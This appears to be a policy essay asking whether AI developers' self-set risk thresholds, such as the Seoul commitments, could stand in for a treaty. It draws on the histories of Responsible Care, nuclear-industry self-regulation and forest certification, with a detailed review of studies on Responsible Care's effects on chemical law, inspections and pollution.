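# Industry Self-Regulation in Chemicals, Nuclear Power and Forestry, and What It Predicts for AI Developers' Own Risk Thresholds

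## What would it mean for AI developers' thresholds to replace a treaty?

Industry self-regulation means rules that an industry's firms write and apply to themselves, usually through an association they control. It tends to appear where one firm's accident can ruin the reputation of all the others. Chemical companies wrote a code of conduct, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The owners of American nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In forestry, environmental groups and timber buyers began to certify well-managed forests after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992. "Private regime" is a broader term for any non-state system of rules, checks and sanctions, including certification schemes that firms do not control.

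Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have published the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or stop. No treaty sets such levels. Some people are content, at least for now, to let the companies set them, while others, including the UN secretary-general, want states to do it. There are decades of evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and forestry on what happens when an industry has private rules where governments might have made public ones.

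### Thresholds and the Seoul commitments

A developer threshold is a level of capability or risk that an AI developer sets for itself, and at which it promises to add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document in which it grades dangerous capabilities, defines a "critical" level of skill at breaking into other people's computer systems. Above that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the critical standard. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, quotes the clause as an early version of the rules it wants. In practice, OpenAI tests its own model, decides whether the model has reached the level OpenAI defined, and holds itself to the consequence.

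A developer's threshold can be anything from a point at which it will examine a model more closely to a point at which it promises to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, uses one of the milder senses in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), where a threshold marks the point at which a model's possible risks warrant deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

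The companies first made such promises jointly in May 2024, when sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. The British government had added more names by February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

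The companies signed a short text, which is reproduced in an online archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its second and fourth paragraphs matter most. Each signatory promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately reduced, would count as intolerable. It would check whether any model had crossed a threshold and how close others were to crossing, explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish all this by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

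As a substitute for a treaty, these commitments leave a good deal out. They set no common threshold, so each of the sixteen signatories could define intolerable risk differently. Each company also assesses its own remaining risk. The signatories accepted no penalty for breaking their commitments, and their only promise on outside scrutiny was to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part. They can also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

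But the drafters seem to have meant company thresholds to accompany government ones, not to replace a treaty. The signatories agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party, and that those governments should have a say in them where appropriate. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers from 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Sixteen months later, campaigners were still asking governments for such thresholds.

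### Red lines and the state of the talks

A red line, unlike a threshold, is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree to prohibit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and a few senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers endorse no particular list, but their examples include uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and capabilities of AI systems, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

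The organisers imagine enforcement through a treaty, national regulators who license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their plan for 2026 is more modest than the headline. By December they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them, so even on their own schedule talks would only have been starting at the end of the year.

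In late November 2026, about five weeks before that deadline, binding limits look distant. The oldest talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a roughly 40-year-old treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons, the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. On 21 November the parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pressed for quick adoption of binding rules. The United States, Israel and Russia voiced opposition, and the forum works by consensus, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*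 (2026).

Talks on frontier models are newer and aim for something less binding. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Gill also pointed to a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, signed by 32 states and the European Commission. The Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing at Bridgetown.

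The United States and China instead agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, though neither side put this in a written statement.

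Some international law already addresses AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but the convention does not regulate the technology itself or set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

### The case for and the case against

Hardly anyone explicitly argues that company thresholds should replace a treaty, so the case for it has to be assembled from the arguments of people who want different things.

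One difference is speed. The Seoul signatories gave themselves about nine months to publish their frameworks, while the Geneva talks will have run for fourteen years by 2028. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador there, was arguing for a treaty when he told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

Another reason to rely on developers is their expertise. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power, where it judges that industry consortia have been key to better safety, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can put AI firms' knowledge and resources to similar use. This is a good reason to have developers help write the rules, but a weaker reason to have them judge their own compliance. The paper does not go that far. It addresses two of its seven recommendations to national regulators,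 and Trager has also signed the red lines call.

The last and probably strongest argument for relying on thresholds is that no treaty is in sight. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Trump administration comes closest to making private rules its policy. Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he brought executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. If the alternative is no rules at all, thresholds are easily the better choice. But they may also make a treaty less likely, because a government that can point to company promises has one less reason to negotiate.

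Guterres has been the most frequent critic of letting developers' thresholds replace a treaty. In September he warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The same month, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Campaigners for red lines add that without a treaty, companies could move to whichever country has the laxest rules.

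The problem underlying these complaints is free riding, in which a company benefits from a shared good reputation without helping to earn it. A developer that halts at its threshold bears the loss alone, while a rival that continues gains the market and still benefits from whatever public trust the first developer earned. Promises that each developer makes separately do not prevent this.

Treaties have a similar problem, though. Guterres says that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. The campaigners reply that determined coalitions produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear weapons ban of 2017 without the largest military powers. They did, but the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. A treaty among middle powers would need some leverage over companies based elsewhere, such as control over market access. French President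 Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Both camps appeal to the same industry. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that nuclear energy, aviation and medicine earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Simpson and colleagues credit industry consortia in two of those three fields. Both could be right if the private bodies worked because they had a public backstop, meaning a state body able to step in with legal force when the private regime fails. Whether they did is a historical question.

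### Substitution, supplement and hardening

"Replace" is too loose a word for what private regimes do to public law. Substitution, as used here, means that a private regime does work that public law would otherwise do. It takes three forms:

- Forestalling: the private regime prevents, delays or weakens a public rule. The bars on a street hear that the council plans a ban on late music, agree among themselves to switch off at eleven, and the council drops its plan.
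- Delegation: a public authority relies on a private body for part of its own job. A transport ministry lets private garages carry out the yearly safety test on cars.
- Gap-filling: the private regime operates where states tried and failed to make a rule. Two towns cannot agree which of them should salt an icy lane on their boundary, so the residents buy the salt.

A private regime can also supplement the law, adding to public rules that remain in force. For example, a restaurant chain may send its own inspectors to its kitchens while the city's health inspectors still visit. A private rule may also harden, which means that legislators later write it into law, as when some restaurants choose to ban smoking and parliament then bans it in all of them.

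These categories can blur into one another over time. Gap-filling turns into forestalling if governments stop trying to agree because the gap seems filled. Delegation often brings regulatory relief, meaning lighter public inspection for firms that belong to a private scheme. A supplement that earns its members such relief has begun to replace some public inspection. Campaigners for red lines hope for hardening, in which states would harmonise, strengthen and then enforce the companies' thresholds.

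### What would count as evidence

Firms have reasons to describe their schemes favorably and campaigners have reasons not to, so it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would show that one of these things happened.

The order of events is the easiest thing to establish. If an industry announces a code while legislators are debating a bill, and the bill then dies, the code may have forestalled the law. If the law passes on schedule, forestalling is unlikely. Bills die for many reasons, however, so timing alone proves little. A minister or regulator citing the code as the reason for holding back would be better evidence.

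It also matters how the law's requirements differed from what they would have been without the scheme. Delegation is usually documented, for example in a statute or an agency policy under which officials accept a private inspection in place of their own. There is no such record when a scheme forestalls a law, because the missing law can't be observed. The best available evidence is a comparison with a similar country, or an earlier period, that had no scheme.

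Whether firms behaved differently is a separate question, since a code could make factories safer while blocking a good law, or do neither. The natural test is to compare members with similar firms outside, before and after the members joined. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because a clean firm may join when membership requires little change, and a dirty one may join to look cleaner. Researchers can't compare members with outsiders in US nuclear power, because every company that runs a power reactor belongs to the industry's institute. They can only study the trend over time, which also has other causes. AI may pose the same problem, because so many of the leading developers signed at Seoul.

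### The three industries

The table outlines the regimes. The chemical and nuclear entries describe the United States unless they name another country, and the forestry entries describe the Forest Stewardship Council, the first global certification scheme.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Forestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | No forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit, 1992 |
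| Private regime | Responsible Care | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Forest Stewardship Council |
| Founding year | 1985 in Canada, 1988 in the United States | 1979 | 1993 |
| Who writes the rules | The chemical makers' trade association | The institute, which reactor owners fund | Members in three chambers: environmental, social and economic |
| Who checks | Firms themselves at first; outside auditors since the mid-2000s | The institute's teams, with staff on loan from other reactor operators | Independent certification companies |
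| Penalty | Expulsion from the association | A poor rating, which fellow chief executives see and which can raise insurance costs | Loss of the certificate and the label |
| Public rules | Federal and state law on pollution, toxic substances and plant safety | Licensing and inspection by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | National forest laws; no global treaty |

Forestry relies on third-party certification, in which an outside body audits a firm and issues or withholds a certificate. The nuclear institute checks its own members, but a federal regulator can shut down a reactor regardless of the institute's view. AI thresholds, like forestry certification, have no treaty above them. They are closer to chemicals in who writes the rules, and the outside checking that the Seoul signatories agreed to is about as limited as Responsible Care's was at the start.

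## Did Responsible Care replace chemical safety law?

Responsible Care mostly did not replace chemical safety law. The United States adopted most of its federal law on chemical accidents between 1986 and 1996, and the industry's code was in place for most of that decade without preventing any of it. Responsible Care did substitute for public rules in smaller ways. Federal safety inspectors seem to have treated its members more leniently, and in 2002 the industry could offer a private security code while it opposed a security law.

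### From Bhopal to the American launch

Chemical companies had a reputation problem before Bhopal, and the larger ones knew they shared it. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people at various distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow in particular, while people farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the whole industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the programme to Dow's realisation that it could run its plants impeccably and still get little credit.

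The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983, after the extent of the contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on an old chemical dump, became clearer. Others were unwilling to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had taken due care before an accident.

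In December 1984, about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, puts the toll at at least 3,000 dead and about 200,000 injured. The Canadian association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. Task forces from member companies later wrote six detailed codes with 152 elements, and a panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, typically reviewed six or seven drafts of each. The codes covered chemicals from "cradle to grave", an approach the association took from a government consultation on reforming Canada's toxics law. So in Canada, public law influenced the private code while it was still being written.

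Eight months after Bhopal, a release of the same chemical from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent 134 people to hospital, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*, a documentary project that drew on internal industry papers. In a 1987 survey, members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade body, ranked the public's low opinion of them as their first or second biggest problem. The CMA adopted Responsible Care in 1988, made it a condition of membership in 1989 and advertised it to the public in April 1990, so histories give different starting dates. The association later renamed itself the American Chemistry Council (ACC).

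King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report from CMA data that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The 1990 figures came too late to have prompted Responsible Care, but the 1987 survey leaves little doubt that public opinion was worrying its founders.

Public relations was therefore part of the design from the start. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy organisation that has published an archive of industry documents, found that the CMA had test-marketed every aspect of the programme before the 1990 launch. The CMA spent nearly $3 million on print advertisements that April, and from 1991 it committed $10 million a year for five years to public outreach, of which $8.5 million was for advertising. This spending doesn't make the programme a sham.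 Gunningham thought some executives had concluded that, because explosions can't be hidden, they could not improve the industry's image without improving the plants.

### Rules about procedure

American members of Responsible Care accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices and covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which means looking after a product once it has left the factory.

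These practices specified which procedures firms should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution prevention code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without fixing an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Nash (2002) notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the distribution code called for safety measures appropriate to the level of risk, and that each company decided what was appropriate.

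Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. At first companies had no deadline for completing the codes, and only the consultant who totalled the results saw individual firms' scores. The CMA's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had expelled none, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it limits the penalties competitors can jointly impose on one another.

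The industry's slogan was "Don't trust us, track us", but outsiders had trouble doing so. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), written for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, reported that more than three quarters of the companies the group's researchers called failed to answer basic questions.

The association gradually tightened the scheme. From 1994 a member could ask for a visit by a team of industry managers and outsiders, which checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report. About half of the members had had a visit by July 2000. In 1996 the board set a deadline of December 1999 for putting every practice in place, and it began giving the names of members that were behind to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance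 and send them the ranking. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) dates compulsory certification by independent auditors to 2005, eleven years after Canada had introduced outside verification.

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) reduced public participation, however, when it disbanded its Public Advisory Panel in 2001. The panel of outsiders had advised it since 1989. In its closing statement, the panel acknowledged the council's right to take advice elsewhere but said it was disappointed and worried about Responsible Care's integrity.

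A company could do all of this and still run a dangerous plant, so Responsible Care was a poor replacement for a safety law for about its first fifteen years. It might still have persuaded legislators that they did not need a law.

### The public rules of the same years

By 1982, ten states already had laws that let workers find out which toxic chemicals they handled, and by the end of 1985, 35 state legislatures had 100 right-to-know bills before them. In October 1986, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of the pollution that individual plants release. The list embarrassed companies. Their share prices sometimes fell when the figures came out, and PBS cites an analysis which found that the firms with the biggest falls then spent the most on cleaning up. A Dow executive said that mandatory disclosure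 had done more than all other legislation to get companies to cut emissions voluntarily.

Four years later Congress amended the Clean Air Act and, for the first time, made preventing chemical accidents a federal duty in its own right. It ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write detailed rules protecting workers inside the plant, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write detailed rules protecting people living outside it.

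| Public rule | Date | What it requires | Responsible Care in the US at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | October 1986 | Plants tell local emergency planners what hazardous chemicals they hold, and many report toxic releases every year | Not yet adopted |
| Accident provisions of the Clean Air Act Amendments | November 1990 | Operators have a general duty to prevent accidental releases; OSHA and the EPA must write rules; a new board investigates accidents | A condition of CMA membership, with no deadline |
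| OSHA's Process Safety Management standard | February 1992 | Plants with large quantities of listed chemicals analyse hazards, train workers, maintain equipment and investigate incidents | Self-assessment only |
| EPA's Risk Management Program rule | June 1996 | Plants assess worst-case releases, run a prevention programme and file a plan with the EPA, from June 1999 | Optional outside verification; deadline set for December 1999 |

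### Did the code prevent, delay or shape them?

The dates rule out the simplest version of the claim that Responsible Care prevented new laws. Congress passed the right-to-know law two years before the CMA adopted the code, and the 1990 amendments two years after, at the height of the advertising campaign.

It is harder to rule out that Responsible Care delayed regulation. OSHA finished its rule about three months after Congress's deadline. The EPA was due to finish by November 1993 but took until June 1996. However, the EPA missed many of its deadlines under the 1990 amendments, so this delay is weak evidence that reassurance from Responsible Care slowed it down.

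Canada is a cleaner test because the industry there admitted that it hoped to forestall or influence future regulation, which Moffet and colleagues list among the programme's main objectives. The association's president warned in a speech that public mistrust could bring "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". The government strengthened its control over toxic substances anyway, in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1988.

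Scholars mostly agree about the motive for Responsible Care. Gunningham wrote that it was meant partly to weaken demands for stricter regulation, and Nash concluded that codes of this kind had served mainly to improve public opinion and forestall government regulation. Givel's *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care* (2007) was harsher and, as *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health* (2025) appears to summarise it, presents the programme's main goal as changing public perception and opposing stricter health and environmental legislation. The CMA said the programme would improve members' performance and thereby the public's view of them. Joseph Rees, whose 1997 study King and Lenox use, was more hopeful and saw trade associations as central to a middle way between government regulation and leaving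 firms alone.

A motive to head off regulation doesn't show that Responsible Care did so, though, and where the industry did hold back public rules, it seems to have done so mainly by lobbying. PBS describes a CMA contingency fund for fighting citizens' ballot initiatives, with an estimated cost of $25 million to $70 million. The association used the fund five times, first in 1989 against a Massachusetts initiative to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. When PBS published its account in 2001, no citizens' right-to-know initiative had passed since California's in 1986.

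The association was less successful in Washington. In 1995, at the industry's urging, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the EPA drop any of the 286 chemicals it was adding to the Toxics Release Inventory unless it could prove their dangers within six months. A Senate filibuster killed the bill. The CMA then sued to remove the chemicals and lost in August 1997. The association was trying to shrink the main public tool for tracking its members while asking the public to track them.

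Industry did help shape the content of the accident rules. While Congress was working on the Clean Air Act amendments, members of a CMA environmental committee considered the association's own alternative to the proposed section on toxic air pollution, according to the committee's minutes. OSHA drew on recommendations that ORC, a consultancy for large employers, had sent it in 1988. Industry practice became law in this case, but not through Responsible Care.

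Plant security provides the best evidence that Responsible Care forestalled legislation. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey proposed a law that would have made chemical plants assess their vulnerability to attack and consider safer processes. In June 2002 the ACC added a security code to Responsible Care. A Senate committee approved Corzine's bill unanimously the following month, but the full Senate never passed it. Benton (2003), in a report for the campaign group Common Cause, examined the ACC's role in blocking security legislation. Congress did not authorise federal security rules for chemical plants until October 2006. This sequence is consistent with the code forestalling legislation, or at least delaying it by four years, and the ACC could tell senators that its members were already acting. It is impossible to say whether the code changed any votes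 that lobbying alone would not have changed. The federal security programme lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

Responsible Care also applied only to companies that joined, a weakness that tightening the program would not have fixed. Gunningham observed that small firms often have the worst safety and environmental problems and the least money to solve them. In Australia, the association that represented many of the smaller companies withdrew from Responsible Care, partly because of the cost. Gunningham doubted that even willing firms would keep spending without some assurance that their competitors were doing the same. He proposed co-regulation, in which government and outside parties oversee the industry's own scheme. A law covers firms that stay out of such a scheme and protects members from being undercut.

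### Fewer planned inspections

Responsible Care may also have earned its members regulatory relief under existing laws. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) tested this by comparing OSHA inspections of Responsible Care participants with those of other firms.

OSHA inspects some plants after an accident or a worker's complaint and plans other inspections in advance. The two economists relied mainly on planned inspections, because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. Fewer inspections after complaints at members' plants might simply mean that the plants were safer and workers had less to complain about. A fall in planned inspections is harder to explain that way.

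They used three measures: the chance of any inspection, the chance that an inspection was planned, and the intensity of planned inspections. Participants had fewer planned inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection did not fall, because unplanned visits continued. But planned inspections are more stringent, so the paper concludes that participants received significantly less regulatory attention.

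Inspections could also affect membership, since a company might join Responsible Care because inspectors have been troubling it, or stay out because they have not. In a 2016 conference version of the study, Li and Khanna addressed this with a statistical method called a control function. They first estimated what made firms join, then added the part of the decision that this estimate could not explain to their model of inspections. If some hidden factor affected both joining and inspection, the added term should account for it. The method usually needs at least one factor that influences joining but has no direct influence on inspections, and that lack of direct influence is difficult to prove. Still, this is much better evidence than a raw comparison of members with non-members.

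This relief amounts to partial substitution, but not formal delegation. In November 2005, OSHA and the ACC signed an alliance to share guidance and training and to explain how Responsible Care compared with OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. Those programmes excuse workplaces with exemplary records from planned inspections after OSHA has examined them, but the alliance contained no such exemption. OSHA's staff may simply have taken membership as a sign of lower risk.

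If members did run safer plants, that was a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors. But King and Lenox found that members cut toxic releases no faster than comparable firms outside the programme, which is some reason to doubt that their plants were safer.

### The accident rules since 2013

In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing fifteen people. The owner was a small farm supplier, a kind of business that chemical manufacturers' associations do not reach. The EPA responded by strengthening its Risk Management Program in January 2017, at the end of the Obama administration. The first Trump administration cancelled most of the changes in 2019.

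The Biden administration restored many of them and added more in March 2024, in a rule titled *Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention*. The rule requires some refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies, and a company that has had an accident must look for the root cause and hire an outside auditor. Plants must also plan for natural hazards and power failures. Most of these duties were to begin in May 2027, which gave opponents time to contest them. In March 2025, with Trump back in office, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. The agency can trim the programme but cannot abolish it without Congress, because the 1990 amendments require the EPA to have one. Elections explain these reversals better than anything in the industry's code.

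Support for the Chemical Safety Board, the accident investigator that Congress created in 1990, has been equally uncertain. The board did not open until 1998 because it had no funding. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, so it relies on publishing the causes of accidents and recommending changes to companies, regulators and trade associations. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed closing it, as Trump had in his first term, when Congress kept funding it. Responsible Care has had no equivalent of the board. Its verification teams of the 1990s gave their reports to the company they had visited, and the company decided who else could read them.

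## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care probably did not make its members' plants cleaner. It may have made them safer in its first years, but the evidence for that comes from one study, in which two methods gave estimates of the gain that differ more than fourfold. From 2005 the programme required members to hire outside auditors, and researchers have found no measurable effect of the audits on pollution or accidents.

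Researchers disagree mostly because they adjust in different ways for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Members' plants were larger than other plants and more often made dirtier chemicals, so they might have polluted more and had more accidents even if the programme worked well.

### Pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, an unusually good source because it covers both members and non-members of Responsible Care. They studied the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were big companies that owned about a third of the plants.

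King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the inventory includes both phosgene, a war gas, and food colouring, so a simple total of pounds released would have been misleading. They divided each release by the amount above which federal law requires a company to report an accidental spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

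They also had to allow for a plant's size and what it makes. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally release. A plant's "relative emissions" are the difference between its actual releases and that estimate.

In an invented example, glue factories with 100 workers normally release 40 weighted units a year, and those with 400 workers release 130. Factory A has 100 workers and releases 60 units, while factory B has 400 workers and releases 110. B pollutes more in total, but A is 20 units above the norm for its size and B is 20 below. If the usual spread among glue factories is also 20 units, A scores +1 and B scores −1. A company that owns both gets the average of the two scores weighted by size, here −0.6, and so counts as cleaner than its competitors. Because King and Lenox recalculated the norm every year,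 the score only compares a plant with its rivals. If A cuts its releases to 50 the next year while the norm for its size falls from 40 to 30 and the spread stays the same, A still scores +1.

The firms that joined in 1990 were larger than the others, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which companies they recognised. This pattern fits the idea that the firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation were the most willing to pay to repair it. But members also had higher relative emissions than other firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry.

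King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined to protect themselves. A company sued after an accident can cite its membership as a sign that it follows accepted practice, which helps companies with the worst records most. But dirty companies may also have joined because they had the most to learn from competitors, and King and Lenox concede that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. There was also no later rush of dirty companies, since those that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 looked much like the existing members.

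Joining Responsible Care did not seem to help. In a model that compared members with non-members, members improved their relative emissions more slowly, by about 0.045 of a point a year on the scale in the glue example. King and Lenox then ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so controls for lasting differences between firms. In that model, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

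The fixed-effects model controls better for hidden differences between firms, but it estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and there were few of them. None of the main models explains more than about 7% of the variation in firms' improvement, partly because a plant's pollution tends to drop suddenly when it installs a new process and then stay flat for years. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed improvement up.

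Total toxicity-weighted emissions meanwhile fell by nearly half. The fall accelerated after 1990, which fits the timing of Responsible Care, but mostly among companies outside the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox wondered whether the programme had turned activists' attention to the firms that had not joined. It might have, but Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the law applied to members and non-members alike.

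Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought that neither of King and Lenox's models settled whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. The simpler model ignored firms' reasons for joining, which could have biased the result in either direction. The fixed-effects model relied on the few plants that changed membership status and on poor data about plant size. King and Lenox knew how many people each plant employed in 1996 and estimated earlier years mostly from the "production ratio" that plants report, which is this year's output divided by last year's. Companies calculated this ratio inconsistently, so a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

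Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employment figures instead, and they used instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join. An instrumental variable here is a circumstance that made a firm more likely to join but did not otherwise affect how much a particular plant polluted. Their example is Dow, with one plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana. If regulators or local politicians in New Jersey make Dow clean up there, Dow has to do part of what Responsible Care asks anyway, so joining costs it less and it is more likely to join. If it does, the Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If plants like that one end up cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such push, the programme is probably the reason.

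This method does not work for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample the study used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

These circumstances might affect pollution in ways other than through membership. Dow's engineers might apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, and a firm that had belonged to the association for decades might have older plants. The instruments did pass the statistical tests that can detect a bad instrument.

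The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership seems to have set a plant back by nearly four years. Members were still cutting their pollution, but by less than expected of similar plants that had not joined.

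The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant and could have been anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Significant increases, of 7% to 9%, appeared only when the model let the effect vary over time. Such a large change between drafts shows that the estimate depends a good deal on modelling choices. But no version showed that joining made the average member cleaner, and in the draft the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants.

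### The industry's own figures

In the raw figures, Responsible Care members' plants cut toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft. These figures accurately reflect what the companies reported.

However, members' plants started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that the worst plants improved fastest whether or not their owners had joined, presumably because they still had easy improvements to make. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger controlled for each plant's pollution the year before, the members' advantage disappeared. The inventory also consists of plants' own reports. Pollution per employee is a rough measure too, because a plant that automates will look dirtier even if it releases no more per tonne of product.

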